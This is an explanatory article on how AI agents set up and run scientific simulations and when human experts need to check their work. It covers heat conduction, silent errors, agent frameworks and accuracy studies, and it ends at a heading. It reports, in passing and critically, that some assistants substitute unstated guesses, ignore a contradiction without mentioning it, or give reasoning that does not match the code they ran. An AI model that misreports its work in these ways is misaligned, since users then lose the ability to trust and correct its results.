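# Human judgement when AI assistants set up and interpret scientific simulations

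## What goes into a simulation and what AI assistants now do

A scientific simulation predicts how a physical system will behave by solving equations that describe it. Engineers use simulations to estimate the drag on a car or the stress in a bridge before building it, and scientists use them to study things that are hard to observe directly, such as fluid moving through rock or the motion of single atoms. Setting up a simulation used to require someone who knew both the physics and a difficult piece of software. Over the past few years, researchers and software companies have built AI assistants that do much of this work. The user describes a problem in ordinary language. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then writes the input files, runs the simulation software and reports the result. An assistant that works through many such steps by itself is called an agent.

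A wrong simulation can produce plots as tidy as those from a correct one. What goes into a simulation determines which parts of the work still need a person who understands the physics, and how that person can tell whether the simulation is correct. Even a very small simulation has nearly all the parts of a larger one.

### A metal bar, from question to answer

Suppose a steel bar 20 cm long connects a hot plate at 100 °C to a water-cooled block at 20 °C. A plastic clip that softens at 70 °C sits at the middle of the bar. Will the clip get hot enough to soften?

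Before any software comes into it, someone has to decide what to leave out. The bar loses heat to the surrounding air, and the plate radiates a little heat straight at the clip. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, describe this kind of choice as difficult and very knowledge-intensive, even though it comes before a single line of input. Say the engineer ignores the air, which can only make the bar cooler, and judges that a plate at 100 °C radiates too little across ten centimetres to matter. Heat then moves only along the bar, and the temperature T at position x and time t obeys the heat equation:

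ρc ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x²

Here ρ is the density of the metal, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, and k is its thermal conductivity. The left side is the rate at which a thin slice of the bar stores heat, and the right side is the rate at which heat flows into the slice minus the rate at which it flows out.

The geometry is a line 20 cm long, which assumes that the temperature hardly varies across the bar's thickness. That is reasonable for a thin bar but doubtful for a thick one that touches the plate at one corner. For a real machine part, the engineer would also have to choose which bolts and holes to leave out.

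A simulation needs data for the specific type of steel being used, and software cannot tell which type of bar is on the bench. Plain carbon steel conducts heat about three times as well as common stainless steel. This difference doesn't change the clip's final temperature, because both ends of the bar have fixed temperatures, but it considerably changes how long the clip takes to get there. The slowest part of the warm-up fades with a time constant of L²ρc/(π²k), where L is the length of the bar. The time constant is about five minutes for carbon steel and seventeen for stainless.

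Boundary conditions specify what happens at the edges, and initial conditions specify the state at the start. The bar's left end is held at 100 °C and its right end at 20 °C, and the whole bar starts at 20 °C. Someone has to check the apparatus to find out whether the cooling water really keeps the block at 20 °C while heat flows into it. Conditions are also easy to leave out. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation platform. MOOSE fills in missing conditions with defaults, which are the values used when nobody specifies any. It treats a boundary with no condition as perfectly insulated, and it starts the calculation from zero if the input file gives no starting temperature.

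A computer cannot store a temperature for every point on a line, so the software cuts the bar into short segments, perhaps twenty of 1 cm each, and calculates one temperature at each joint. This set of segments is the mesh. Once the bar has settled, the heat equation reduces to a simple rule, that every interior temperature equals the average of its two neighbours:

Tᵢ = (Tᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ₊₁) / 2

Twenty segments are plenty here because the true temperature profile is a straight line. A weld or a thin coating would need much shorter segments there, and the engineer has to suspect this before seeing any results.

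The solver is the part of the program that finds temperatures satisfying the rule. A common method starts from a guess and adjusts it repeatedly. After each pass, the solver computes the residual, a measure of how far the current temperatures are from satisfying the rule. When the residual drops below a tolerance the user set beforehand, the run has converged and the solver stops. A sensible tolerance leaves an error that is small compared with the margin the decision depends on, which for the clip is ten degrees.

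The output is a list of temperatures, with 60 °C at the middle of the bar, and someone still has to interpret it. The clip survives if the plate stays at 100 °C, but if the plate overshot to 120 °C, the middle of the bar would reach 70 °C, leaving no margin. The calculation does not show whether plates of this kind overshoot.

### Why a converged run can be wrong

If the right-hand condition is missing from the input file and the software insulates by default, heat enters the bar from the plate but cannot leave, so the whole bar rises to 100 °C. Every temperature still equals the average of its neighbours, the residual shrinks as smoothly as before, and the log shows a normal finish. A converged run shows that the computer solved some system of equations but, as Song and colleagues point out, not that it solved the intended ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, make the same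 observation about fluid flow, where a solver can finish normally with apparently converged residuals even when the physical models or boundaries are unsuitable.

Engineers also call an answer "converged" when it stops changing as they make the mesh finer. This is better evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it would not have helped here, because the insulated bar gives 100 °C on any mesh.

Three checks, done in order, catch different kinds of error. The first is for intent fidelity, Song and colleagues' term for agreement between the problem the input file encodes and the problem the user meant. For the bar, this means looking in the file for the 20 °C at the right end. Verification asks whether the computer solved the encoded equations correctly. Here it can be done by hand, because the exact answer is a straight line from 100 to 20. Validation asks whether the equations represent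 reality well enough for the purpose, and it requires a measurement. If a thermometer taped to the middle of the real bar reads 54 °C, ignoring heat loss to the air made the result about six degrees too high, which is harmless for this clip but might not be for another question. Song and colleagues put intent fidelity first because the other two checks presuppose that the file states what its author intended. An engineer who skips it can verify the solution for the insulated bar very precisely without noticing that it is the wrong problem.

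The word "validate" is not always used in the same way. In *Talking to your simulator*, Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026) describe JutulGPT, an assistant they built at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF for simulating underground reservoirs. In its "validate" phase, the assistant runs the code and reads the solver's diagnostics. The researchers count a completed run as real evidence, with some reason, because their simulator enforces conservation laws and checks its inputs as it runs. But this phase uses no measurements, and they say that a simulation can be "numerically convergent, and still answer the wrong question".

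### Benign, loud and silent errors

The insulated bar is an example of what Park, Chung and colleagues call a silent error in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026). They built Paimon, an assistant for molecular dynamics simulations, which compute the forces on every atom and move each atom forward by a small step in time. Each step is a few femtoseconds (fs), or millionths of a billionth of a second.

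Suppose the user asks for time steps of 2 fs. If the assistant writes 1 fs, the error is benign, because the run needs twice as many steps but the physics stays sound. If it writes 10 fs, the error is loud, because the simulation crashes at once. Errors that let a run finish but produce obviously absurd output are also loud. If it writes 3 fs, the error is silent, because the input file differs from the request by a single digit and the simulation runs to the end, producing plausible data with corrupted thermodynamics.

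Park and colleagues treat the three classes as regions of a continuous range, whose borders depend on the physics and the software. OpenFOAM, a free and widely used package for fluid flow, stops with an error message if a boundary has no entry, so the omission that silently insulated the bar would produce an error there. They also hold that only inspecting the simulation script can catch a silent error, which seems slightly too strong. A person who repeated part of the 3 fs run at 1 fs, or who watched for drift in an energy that should stay constant, would have a good chance of noticing, though nothing in the output would give them a reason to check.

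### How an assistant works

Early attempts to have a language model write a whole simulation in one go mostly failed. Lie and colleagues report that their first version either returned an existing example unchanged or invented code that did not work. They and many other groups succeeded with a loop in which the assistant interprets the request, retrieves documentation, writes the input, runs it, reads the errors, fixes them, and reports once the run completes.

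Foam-Agent, which Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Foam-Agent 2.0*, built for OpenFOAM, shows the loop in detail. An OpenFOAM simulation is a folder of text files that have to agree with one another. In one demonstration the user supplied a mesh of a wing section made of several parts and asked for air entering at 9 metres per second. Foam-Agent splits such a job among six agents, each of them a language model with its own instructions and tools:

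- The architect classifies the request, searches a library of OpenFOAM's tutorial cases for similar ones, and lists the files to write.
- The meshing agent converts the user's mesh or generates a new one.
- The input writer produces the files in a fixed order: first the run controls and numerical methods, then the physical properties, then the initial and boundary conditions. It has the earlier files in view each time, so that names and values match.
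- The runner executes the simulation and scans the log for error messages.
- The reviewer takes those messages, the files and the history of earlier repairs, and proposes the smallest change that should remove the errors. The runner then tries again.
- The visualisation agent draws pictures if the user wanted any.

For the wing section, the resulting flow closely matched that of a simulation a human expert had prepared, though the numerical methods differed slightly. Across 110 test cases, the reviewer accounted for most of the improvement, raising the share that ran from roughly half to 88.2 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

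Those percentages count simulations that ran. By the same standard, Foam-Agent stops repairing the files and returns them as soon as a run succeeds. Its reviewer relies on OpenFOAM's error messages to fix errors, so silent errors, which produce no message, reach the user uncorrected.

### What assistants do in late 2026

Foam-Agent's division of labour now looks partly unnecessary. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) gave computer-aided engineering (CAE) simulation tasks to general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which companies sell for writing software. The best agent succeeded on 96.4 percent of the 110 fluid-flow cases, where success meant that the computed flow matched a reference solution within a set tolerance. This test is stricter than Foam-Agent's, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference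 between the two percentages. Repeated attempts and documentation both helped a great deal. With only two calls to OpenFOAM's tools per case, enough to make a mesh and run the solver once, the success rate was 71.8 percent. Without access to tutorials, it was 80.9 percent. Telling the agent to reflect on its own files before running them made no difference.

These cases are easier than they sound because, as Yin and colleagues note, the benchmark mostly varies parameters within OpenFOAM's own tutorials, so an agent that has just read the relevant tutorial starts close to the answer. Shi and Zhang's best agents solved five of a separate set of 15 problems for the commercial package COMSOL.

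Commercial vendors have meanwhile opened their software to agents. In March, Synopsys (2026) announced its first agentic features for the Ansys simulation products, along with automated model preparation. COMSOL's *Agentic AI Within the Simulation Engineering Space* (2026) describes a standard Codex agent that built, solved and plotted a model from a single prompt, although the prompt came with the geometry, a worked example and reports on a closely related calculation. Dotson's *Neural Concept launches MCP to help AI agents operate commercial CAD tools* (2026) reports that an engineer using one such product cleaned up the geometry of a wheel rim in three minutes instead of a day. This is one customer's case, but anyone who has cleaned up geometry by hand would expect some time saving.

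The same pattern has spread beyond engineering firms. Paimon computes how fast lithium ions move through battery electrolytes, carrying out the steps from preparing the molecules to fitting the final curve. Users of *Aether.jl* (2026), a code for simulating magnetised gas and dust in astrophysics, can ask an agent to configure and run a problem. *ASCEND* (2026) describes an agent that runs computations on shared clusters for a single researcher, who would otherwise submit the jobs and relay the errors by hand.

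According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), the bottleneck has moved from writing code to verifying it. Some of the newest assistants do part of that checking themselves. EasyFoam, built by Yin and colleagues, records whether each setting came from the user's request, a derivation from the physics, a permitted default or an unconfirmed assumption. If an unconfirmed assumption affects the physics, the run does not start until someone clarifies it. EasyFoam completed 72 of 100 demanding fluid-flow tasks but met all the numerical and physical criteria on only 6. It was running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models, and a better one would presumably narrow the gap. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in simulations of wind around buildings, in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*. On 28 of 30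 tasks, an ordinary agent scored at least as many points as complete files and run records could earn, but it earned any credit for its numbers on only 6.

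## Deciding whether assistants should support experts or take over from them

Assistants complete many more simulations than they get physically right, so a person or software has to identify the wrong ones. In one arrangement, called augmentation, the assistant does the laborious parts, while a domain expert sets the problem and decides whether to accept the result. A domain expert here is someone who can judge the physics and the method independently of the assistant. In the other arrangement, the assistant takes over from the expert, the user receives its answer directly, and software does any checking.

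### The argument for keeping an expert

Giabbanelli, Beverley and colleagues (2025), in *From Over-Reliance to Smart Integration*, use a distinction from software engineering to argue for augmentation. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as file formats and incompatible programs, while essential complexity belongs to the problem itself. They want language models to handle the accidental complexity so that people can concentrate on the essential. For the steel bar, writing the input file in MOOSE's syntax is accidental complexity, and deciding whether to ignore the air is essential complexity.

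The fuller argument has four premises:

1. Requests are underspecified: what the user writes leaves open choices that change the answer.
2. A completed run is weak evidence that those choices were right.
3. Recognising a wrong choice takes knowledge of the domain.
4. Someone has to answer for the result, and nobody can properly answer for what they are unable to judge.

Therefore a domain expert should set the problem and judge the result, and the assistant should work in between.

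The conclusion does not quite follow. Domain knowledge is necessary, but the premises do not establish that a person must supply it, and a language model's training covers more physics than most engineers have studied. The argument also needs the assumption that assistants cannot yet apply this knowledge reliably to their own work, which is an empirical claim and the one most likely to stop being true. The best coding agents already solve nearly all fluid-flow cases that resemble published tutorials, but they solved only a minority of the COMSOL problems they were given. At Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute in Seattle, a system called AutoDiscovery proposed medical hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. It became much more useful once researchers contributed their own knowledge.

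Better models will also reduce the problem of underspecified requests. Giabbanelli (2026), in *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation*, notes that non-experts tend to leave parts of a task implicit and to be overconfident about the results. An assistant that asked good questions could draw out much of what they leave implicit. But training won't reveal whether the cooling water really holds the block at 20 °C. Someone has to check, and that person needs to know the apparatus, not necessarily the physics. So this premise supports keeping a person involved, but it doesn't show that the person must be an expert.

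A completed run is weak evidence that a simulation is correct, because a simulation can finish even if it was set up incorrectly. The insulated bar simulation converges no matter who set it up. As models improve, a larger share of completed runs will be correct, but completion still won't show which ones, though the amount of other evidence supplied with a run can change.

The requirement that someone answer for the result is a norm, so no benchmark could refute it. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* describes the worry behind it as a "responsibility gap", in which an error does harm and no human is clearly responsible. But someone could answer for an assistant's simulations without checking each one, provided the assistant had been tested well enough. A manufacturer likewise answers for its products without inspecting every unit, because it has tested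 the process that makes them.

### The argument for letting the assistant take over

Expert time is scarce. Park and colleagues argue that new machine-learned models of the forces between atoms have reduced the computing needed for atomistic simulation so much that the main bottleneck is now human effort in preparing inputs and analysing data. Requiring an expert to approve every result creates another bottleneck. An agent can run fifty variants of a heat sink overnight, but an engineer who spends an hour reviewing each will need more than a week. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validation as the new bottleneck for AI-assisted science in general.

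Many people who could use a simulation have no expert to ask. If an expert had to review every simulation, a small workshop without access to one could not use simulations and would often have to guess instead. Park and colleagues list easier access for less experienced researchers among the main reasons to automate.

An assistant can also do in minutes what takes an expert days. Software can be stricter than people, because it runs every check every time and has no stake in the result being right.

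### An automated judge in twelve fields

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) tested how much of an expert's checking can be automated. In this system, one agent turns the request into a specification with six entries: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the quantity of interest and the accuracy required. Before anything runs, a second agent, the Judge, checks from the specification that the units agree, that the boundary and initial conditions fit together, that the problem has a single stable solution, that the numerical method will converge to it, and that the computer can handle the necessary resolution. A third agent writes and runs the solver. The Judge then inspects the output for signs of error, such as lost mass or physically impossible values. It can send the work back up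 to three times, or refuse the problem.

Yang used 134 test cases. He had used 12 of them to develop the checks, and 50 were inputs designed to make the system fail. The other 72 came from 12 outside scientists in nine countries, who each submitted six problems they had already solved in their own research. A coordinator outside Yang's company collected them, and Yang fixed the criteria for success before running the first one.

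The system solved 64 of the 72 outside problems (89 percent), compared with 53 percent without the Judge. Of the other eight, the Judge refused three because they had no single stable solution and two because the request was ambiguous. Two ran out of memory, and one produced a wrong answer. Across all 134 cases, silently wrong answers fell from 56 (42 percent) without the Judge to eight with the checks before the run, and to two (1.5 percent) when the output was checked as well. Both remaining errors involved bifurcations, points where a system can go more than one way, as when an overloaded column may buckle to the left or to the right.

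Across the 12 fields, the system was a median of about 480 times faster than the experts at set-up. For reconstructing medical CT images, the system took 12 minutes and the expert five days. But these ratios count an expert's day as 24 hours. With eight-hour days and five-day weeks, the median falls to about 150. The experts also estimated their own times without a common method, and Yang asks readers to treat the ratio only as an order of magnitude. The system would still be faster even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

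Yang says that COMSOL, or the open-source package FEniCS, will be more accurate than his system on any single well-defined problem. His system is for quick first answers in fields where the user lacks numerical expertise. He acknowledges that its error bounds hold only if the specification is right, and a language model writes the specification. Given 20 inputs meant to mislead it, the model wrote wrong equations four times. Yang reports in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught three quarters. It detected them through inconsistent units or impossible parameter values, and a specification that explicitly insulates the far end of the steel bar contains neither. Yang calls his checks validation, but in the sense used above they are mostly verification.

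The evidence is also uneven, because only the CT test, with 200 scans, was large enough for firm statistics. Yang proposes three ways to detect when a problem lies near a bifurcation, and he regards 1.5 percent as a lower bound until someone has tested at least one of them. He is the paper's only author and works for the company that develops the system, a conflict of interest he discloses. However, three outside researchers replicated the results on the 12 development problems.

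He made no formal comparison with a human analyst. He estimates from the replicators' reports that a person could do the same checks by hand in two to four hours per problem, with similar reliability, and that the whole process would still be 10 to 20 times as fast as the experts' usual work. If that is roughly right, replacing experts instead of supporting them saves less time than one would expect from the headline figure. A job that used to take three days would take at most half a day of an expert's time. Full automation would be useful mainly when there are very many simulations or no expert is available.

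### How accurate people are

Yang's tests used the scientists' own solutions as the standard for a correct answer. Several studies that predate AI assistants show how much competent groups' answers can differ.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wanted to know whether it could rely on simulations of blood flow. It asked volunteers to simulate a nozzle 12 millimetres wide that narrows to a 4-millimetre throat and then widens abruptly. Stewart, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Preliminary Results of FDA's "Critical Path" Project*, compared simulations from 28 groups with measurements from three laboratories. Every group had the same dimensions, flow rates and fluid properties, but chose its own software, mesh and turbulence model. The predicted speeds along the centre of the tube varied by 65 to 75 percent in the throat and beyond the widening, while the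 laboratories' measurements downstream varied by less than 20 percent.

Nine participants rated their own experience as beginner, eleven as intermediate and seven as expert. These ratings did not seem to affect how well their simulations fitted the measurements. This counts against using an expert's approval as the test of a good simulation, but the groups were small, and self-ratings may measure confidence more than skill. The organisers still concluded later that training and experience are essential, because some submissions contained elementary errors.

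Toma (2018), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations Using FDA's Idealized Medical Device*, gave the same nozzle to 33 more people, most of them beginners. He told them all to repeat the calculation on different meshes to check that the answer had settled, but when he asked for proof, only 13 had done so. Two of those 13 matched the measurements. Both had rated themselves beginners, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about experience. The 20 who skipped the check do support the claim that software can be stricter than people.

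For a later FDA exercise using a model blood pump, Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, in *Comparison of Interlaboratory Computational Simulations of Flow and Blood Damage*, analysed 24 submissions and found that no participant accurately predicted both pressure and velocity at all six operating conditions. One participant predicted the damage to blood cells correctly at every condition but got the pressure and velocity wrong, so a reviewer who looked only at blood damage would have approved that simulation.

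Molecular simulation has had a similar test. In *Round Robin Study* (Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues, 2017), five German research groups computed the density and energy of four simple liquids, including propane and butane, using eight simulation codes. The groups used the same prescribed molecular models, so their results should have agreed to within statistical noise. Some of the first results differed enormously, mostly because of input errors and miscommunication. The coordinators told each group only which of its results were far from the others', and the group had to find out why. After several rounds over about six months, most gross errors were gone. The remaining spread in density ranged from ±0.2 percent for the easiest cases to ±4.9 percent for the hardest, and it often exceeded the groups' own estimates of statistical uncertainty.

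So an assistant does not have to be flawless to be worth using. But all of these studies measured people building simulations, whereas experts supported by an assistant mostly judge simulations they did not build. The round robin comes closest to testing that judgement. Schappals and colleagues think that some of the errors would have stayed hidden if each group had worked alone, and they add that experienced users make such errors too. Yet the groups found most of the gross errors once an outside comparison gave them a reason to look. An assistant makes it easy to prepare a second simulation separately for comparison, although two simulations by the same AI model may share a mistake.

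### When adding a person makes the result worse

The case for augmentation also depends on a person and an AI system doing better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this for AI in general, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did better when the task was to create something. Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI, but tended to make results worse where the AI was better, presumably because people who cannot tell when the AI is right will overrule some of its good answers and accept some of its bad ones.

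These experiments predate AI agents that can set up and run a simulation. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, often with the same information the AI had. In simulation, the user also knows things that the assistant doesn't, such as what the result is for. Yang's more recent tests give some indirect evidence that this knowledge matters. People had to clarify one of the misleading inputs, and consultation cleared five of the six correct results that the Judge had flagged as suspicious. But no group of experts worked with the system throughout, so the tests cannot show whether experts and the system together would have done better than the Judge alone.

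The objection still has some force. Accepting or rejecting a finished simulation is a decision, the kind of task in which combinations of people and AI performed worse. If software is already better than most engineers at noticing that a time step is too long, an engineer who overrules it will usually be wrong. It is sensible to divide the work according to whether the expert or the software has the relevant information, rather than have the expert repeat checks that software does better.

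### What scientists want to keep in their own hands

For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), Ai2 researchers interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about agents in research. Many would gladly hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and repetitive administration, but they wanted to keep the ability to check it. Several described comparing AI-generated answers with the original publications instead of trusting a summary. Ai2 groups their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how to evaluate them.

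The sample is small and drawn from an existing network of researchers, and the interviews were not specifically about simulation. They record what scientists want, which may differ from what produces the best results. But some interviewees raised a concern that the accuracy studies don't cover, which is how AI use affects learning. An early-career biologist was deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from producing it. The Hastings Center likewise warns that automating routine tasks could weaken the training of future scientists. If engineers learn to recognise a bad boundary condition by writing a few hundred boundary conditions themselves, an organisation that delegates all its set-up work may eventually have no one able to review it.

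### A rule for delegating

In the FDA's work on blood pumps, Malinauskas et al. (2017) hold that the rigour of validation should depend on how much the simulation influences a decision and on what happens to the patient if the decision is wrong. Deciding whether to delegate work to an assistant could start from the same two factors, but should also take into account how likely an error is to get past the checks that run without an expert.

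Let p be the probability that a silent error remains after all automatic checks, d the share of such errors that the expert would catch, C the cost of acting on a wrong result, and H the cost of the expert's time. Review is worth paying for when

p × d × C > H

Yang's figures allow a rough estimate of when review is worthwhile. Suppose that a review takes three hours and catches half of the errors that reach it (the half is an assumption). With no automatic checks, p is 0.42, and review is worthwhile if a wrong result would do harm equivalent to losing more than about 14 hours of an expert's time. With the Judge, p is 0.015, and the threshold rises to 400 hours. If the plastic clip on the steel bar is part of a bench test and takes an hour to replace, nobody needs to review the simulation in either case. If the clip will be used in ten thousand heaters, an expert should review the simulation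 even after it passes the automatic checks.

Both p and d vary. Yang deliberately included many difficult cases, so p may be lower for routine work, but it will be much higher near a bifurcation. If nobody has measured p for a given kind of problem, it is safer to start from the figure without checks. If the reviewer does not know the physics, d is close to zero, so the review adds little even when the stakes are high.

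The rule works better for separate tasks than for a whole simulation. An assistant can convert meshes, write input syntax, submit jobs, repeat a run on finer meshes and draw plots, because mistakes in these tasks are usually obvious or quick to find. Material data and boundary conditions can be checked only against something outside the files, such as a data sheet or the apparatus, so a person with access to it should confirm them whenever a mistake would have serious consequences. The decision about what to leave out is the hardest to check, because nothing in the output shows that an effect is missing. An expert should make that decision unless an error would do almost no harm. Where an omission could be disastrous, an expert's approval is not enough, and someone should take a measurement.

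## Stating the problem and its assumptions before anything is built

An expert can make all the important modelling decisions and still lose control of them by not writing them down. An assistant will usually fill the gaps in an incomplete request with guesses, which look just like the user's chosen values in the input file. The user and the assistant can prevent this by agreeing on a specification, a written statement of the problem, before the assistant builds anything.

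### A cube under compression

In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked a language model to write a simulation of a cube under uniaxial compression (squeezed along one direction) in the structural simulation package Abaqus. The request gave no size, material or load. The reply was a 193-line script, with no clarifying questions. In place of the missing details, the script used steel with a stiffness of 200,000 MPa, a cube 10 mm on each edge, and a top face that moves down by 0.5 mm.

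Each value is reasonable by itself, but they do not fit together. The strain is the shortening divided by the original length, and in a linear elastic model, where stress stays proportional to strain, the stress follows at once:

strain = 0.5 mm / 10 mm = 0.05, or 5 percent

stress ≈ 200,000 MPa × 0.05 = 10,000 MPa

Ordinary structural steel yields, or starts to deform permanently, at about 250 MPa. The computed stress of 10,000 MPa is forty times that. A real cube would yield once its top had moved about 0.0125 mm, and reaching the computed stress would take a load of roughly 100 tonnes on something smaller than a sugar lump. Abaqus would still solve the problem, because the script doesn't specify a yield stress.

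The script also fixed the bottom face in every direction. A cube widens when it is compressed, and a base that cannot widen disturbs the stress around it, so the compression there is no longer uniaxial. The user may not have meant steel, either. Civil engineers routinely crush concrete cubes, often 150 mm on a side, to measure the concrete's strength, and one of them could easily have sent the same request.

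When Lei and colleagues had an assistant settle the task first, it asked about seven things:

- the edge length
- the material, and whether linear elastic behaviour was right
- the type and size of the load
- whether the base should be free to spread sideways
- the units
- the output the user needed
- gravity and other body forces

These questions are good but might not have exposed the error. A user who answered "steel, elastic, 0.5 mm" would have got the same impossible model. A better question includes the arithmetic: "A movement of 0.5 mm implies about 10,000 MPa, forty times the yield stress. Should the steel yield in this model, or is the load smaller?" Any current assistant can do that calculation, so it is worth asking for an estimate of the size of the answer before the assistant builds anything.

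### What the specification should contain

The table below is a completed specification for a more sensible version of the cube. It is based on the checklist that Lei and colleagues gave their assistant, with an added entry for the acceptable error.

| Item | For the cube | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the cube stay elastic under a 20 kN load? | The person who will act on the answer |
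| Quantity of interest | Highest stress; shortening from top to bottom | The same person, with the domain expert |
| Geometry and coordinates | 10 mm cube, bottom face at z = 0, z pointing up | Whoever has the part or the drawing |
| Physics included | Linear elasticity, valid while stress is below 250 MPa | Domain expert |
| Physics excluded | Gravity (the cube weighs 8 g), heating, friction at the plates | Domain expert |
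| Material data and sources | Yield stress 250 MPa (supplier's certificate); stiffness 200,000 MPa and Poisson's ratio 0.3 (handbook) | Whoever can identify the actual steel |
| Every boundary | Bottom: no vertical movement, free to slide. Top: 20 kN downwards, spread evenly, free to slide. Four sides: no load | Domain expert, after looking at the press |
| Initial state | No stress before loading | Domain expert |
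| Units | mm, N, MPa | Assistant proposes, user confirms |
| Acceptable error | 5 percent on both quantities | The person who will act on the answer |
| Mesh and solver settings | Whatever meets the acceptable error | Assistant proposes, domain expert confirms |

Poisson's ratio measures how much the cube widens as it shortens. With everything else settled, a force of 20,000 N over 100 mm² gives a stress of 200 MPa, which shortens the cube by 0.01 mm and keeps the deformation elastic. Few real problems can be solved exactly by hand, but most allow a rough estimate, and the specification is a good place to record it.

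The entry for the included physics states a condition, "valid while stress is below 250 MPa". The assistant can compare this limit with the load before the run and with the computed stress afterwards, which it couldn't do if the entry said only "linear elastic". It also helps to give the reason for each exclusion. For the steel bar, a later user can see from "ignore the air, because it can only make the bar cooler" that the exclusion is safe for a clip that must not overheat, but not for a part that must stay warm.

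Mistakes in coordinates and units are less interesting but easy to make. Abaqus does not keep track of units, so someone who thinks in gigapascals and enters 200 instead of 200,000 in a model that uses megapascals makes the steel a thousand times too soft.

*ODD+LLM* (2026) offers a practical test of how much detail is enough. This audit of 28 published simulations in which language models play the simulated people checked whether an independent programmer could determine each detail from the paper and its linked files or would have to guess. "Agents have a memory module" fails the test because it doesn't specify what enters the memory or when it is cleared. "Steel" and "fixed at the bottom" fail in the same way. A table also helps, because an empty cell is easier to notice than a missing sentence. *VISA* (2026), a protocol for describing agent-based models, uses tables instead of narrative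 so that software can also read the description.

### How often assistants ask

Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SCICONVBENCH*, measured how often assistants get such details by asking the user. They removed information from complete simulation and textbook problems or added contradictions to them, which gave 1,142 flawed requests. The assistant could ask one question at a time before writing its final specification. A second language model played the user and answered only from the complete version of the problem.

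GPT-5.2 was the best of five models at recovering missing information, reaching a correct specification by asking in 52.7 percent of cases. In fluid mechanics, no model exceeded 29.8 percent. The models did worst on missing numerical and solver settings, asking about and settling only 6 to 19 percent of them, compared with 41 to 55 percent for missing geometry. Part of that gap is forgivable, since many users could not say which solver tolerance they want, but an assistant that doesn't ask should at least state which settings it chose.

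One of the requests closely resembles the steel bar. It asked for steady heat conduction through a slab but supplied the equation for temperatures that change with time. The assistant asked for the slab's length and then the temperature at each end, and both times the simulated user told it to make a reasonable assumption. It chose a length of 1 metre and end temperatures of 100 °C and 25 °C, dropped the time-dependent term, and never mentioned the contradiction. The resulting problem is sensible, but we can't tell whether it is the one the user wanted solved, so it is risky to answer a question about a boundary with "make a reasonable assumption".

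The models handled contradictory requests better than incomplete ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 82.7 percent of the contradictory requests through conversation, and explicitly telling it to look for problems raised its rate by 18 percentage points in fluid mechanics. This suggests including limits in a specification alongside the values they apply to. If a specification gives the yield stress with the load, the assistant can recognize an oversized load as a contradiction instead of having to fill in the missing limit.

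The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones probably ask better questions. Somasekharan and colleagues also did not give the test to human engineers, so nobody knows how far the models fell short of a good colleague.

### How JutulGPT asks and keeps a log

*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes JutulGPT, SINTEF's reservoir simulation assistant. Before writing code, JutulGPT breaks the request into parts such as geometry, fluids, wells and schedule, and looks for choices that the request leaves open. It then either asks the user about them or, when working alone, decides for itself and records the decisions in an assumption log. It also logs the documents it retrieved, the code it ran and the repairs it made.

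An early test asked for two simulations of water pushing oil across a square of rock, from a well in one corner to a well in the opposite corner. One was to show favourable displacement, in which the water advances as a stable front, and the other unfavourable displacement, in which it races ahead and leaves oil behind. The difference depends on the mobility ratio:

M = (k_w / μ_w) / (k_o / μ_o)

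Here μ is the viscosity of the water or the oil, and k, the relative permeability, measures how easily each fluid flows through the rock when both are present. Displacement is favourable when M is below 1, so for equal k the water must be more viscous than the oil.

The agent's printed reasoning gets the relation between viscosity and M backwards. It describes the favourable case as "less viscous water displacing more viscous oil" and gives it an M below 1, although thin water and thick oil make M larger than 1. The agent's first draft of the code then set the water's viscosity at five times the oil's, which gives M = 0.2 for equal k and suits the favourable case. After the runs, the researchers asked the agent for an explanation, and it stated the relation correctly. So neither the reasoning nor the explanation is a dependable record of what the code does. Both simulations would have finished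 normally with their labels swapped, so a researcher would need to check the two viscosities next to each label to find the error. Specifying the viscosities instead of the words "favourable" and "unfavourable" prevents this mistake.

The main test was a reservoir 1,000 metres square and 50 metres thick, with three layers of rock bent into a dome. Four wells in the corners injected water, and three inside produced oil. Over ten years the injectors were to pump in one pore volume of water, enough to fill all the pores in the rock. The request deliberately left many details open and ended: "Consult me for important decisions, and explicitly state all assumptions."

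The agent behaved roughly as one would want a capable junior colleague to. It asked the user about porosity (the fraction of the rock that is empty space), the viscosities and densities of the fluids, the relative permeabilities, the initial state, the wells and the height of the dome. For each it proposed a value with a short physical reason. The user replaced the proposed constant porosity with one that varies from place to place. The agent then calculated the pore volume of the bent grid, used it to work out the injection rates, and fixed several errors before the ten-year simulation ran to the end on 300,000 cells.

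### Three attempts to rebuild the reservoir

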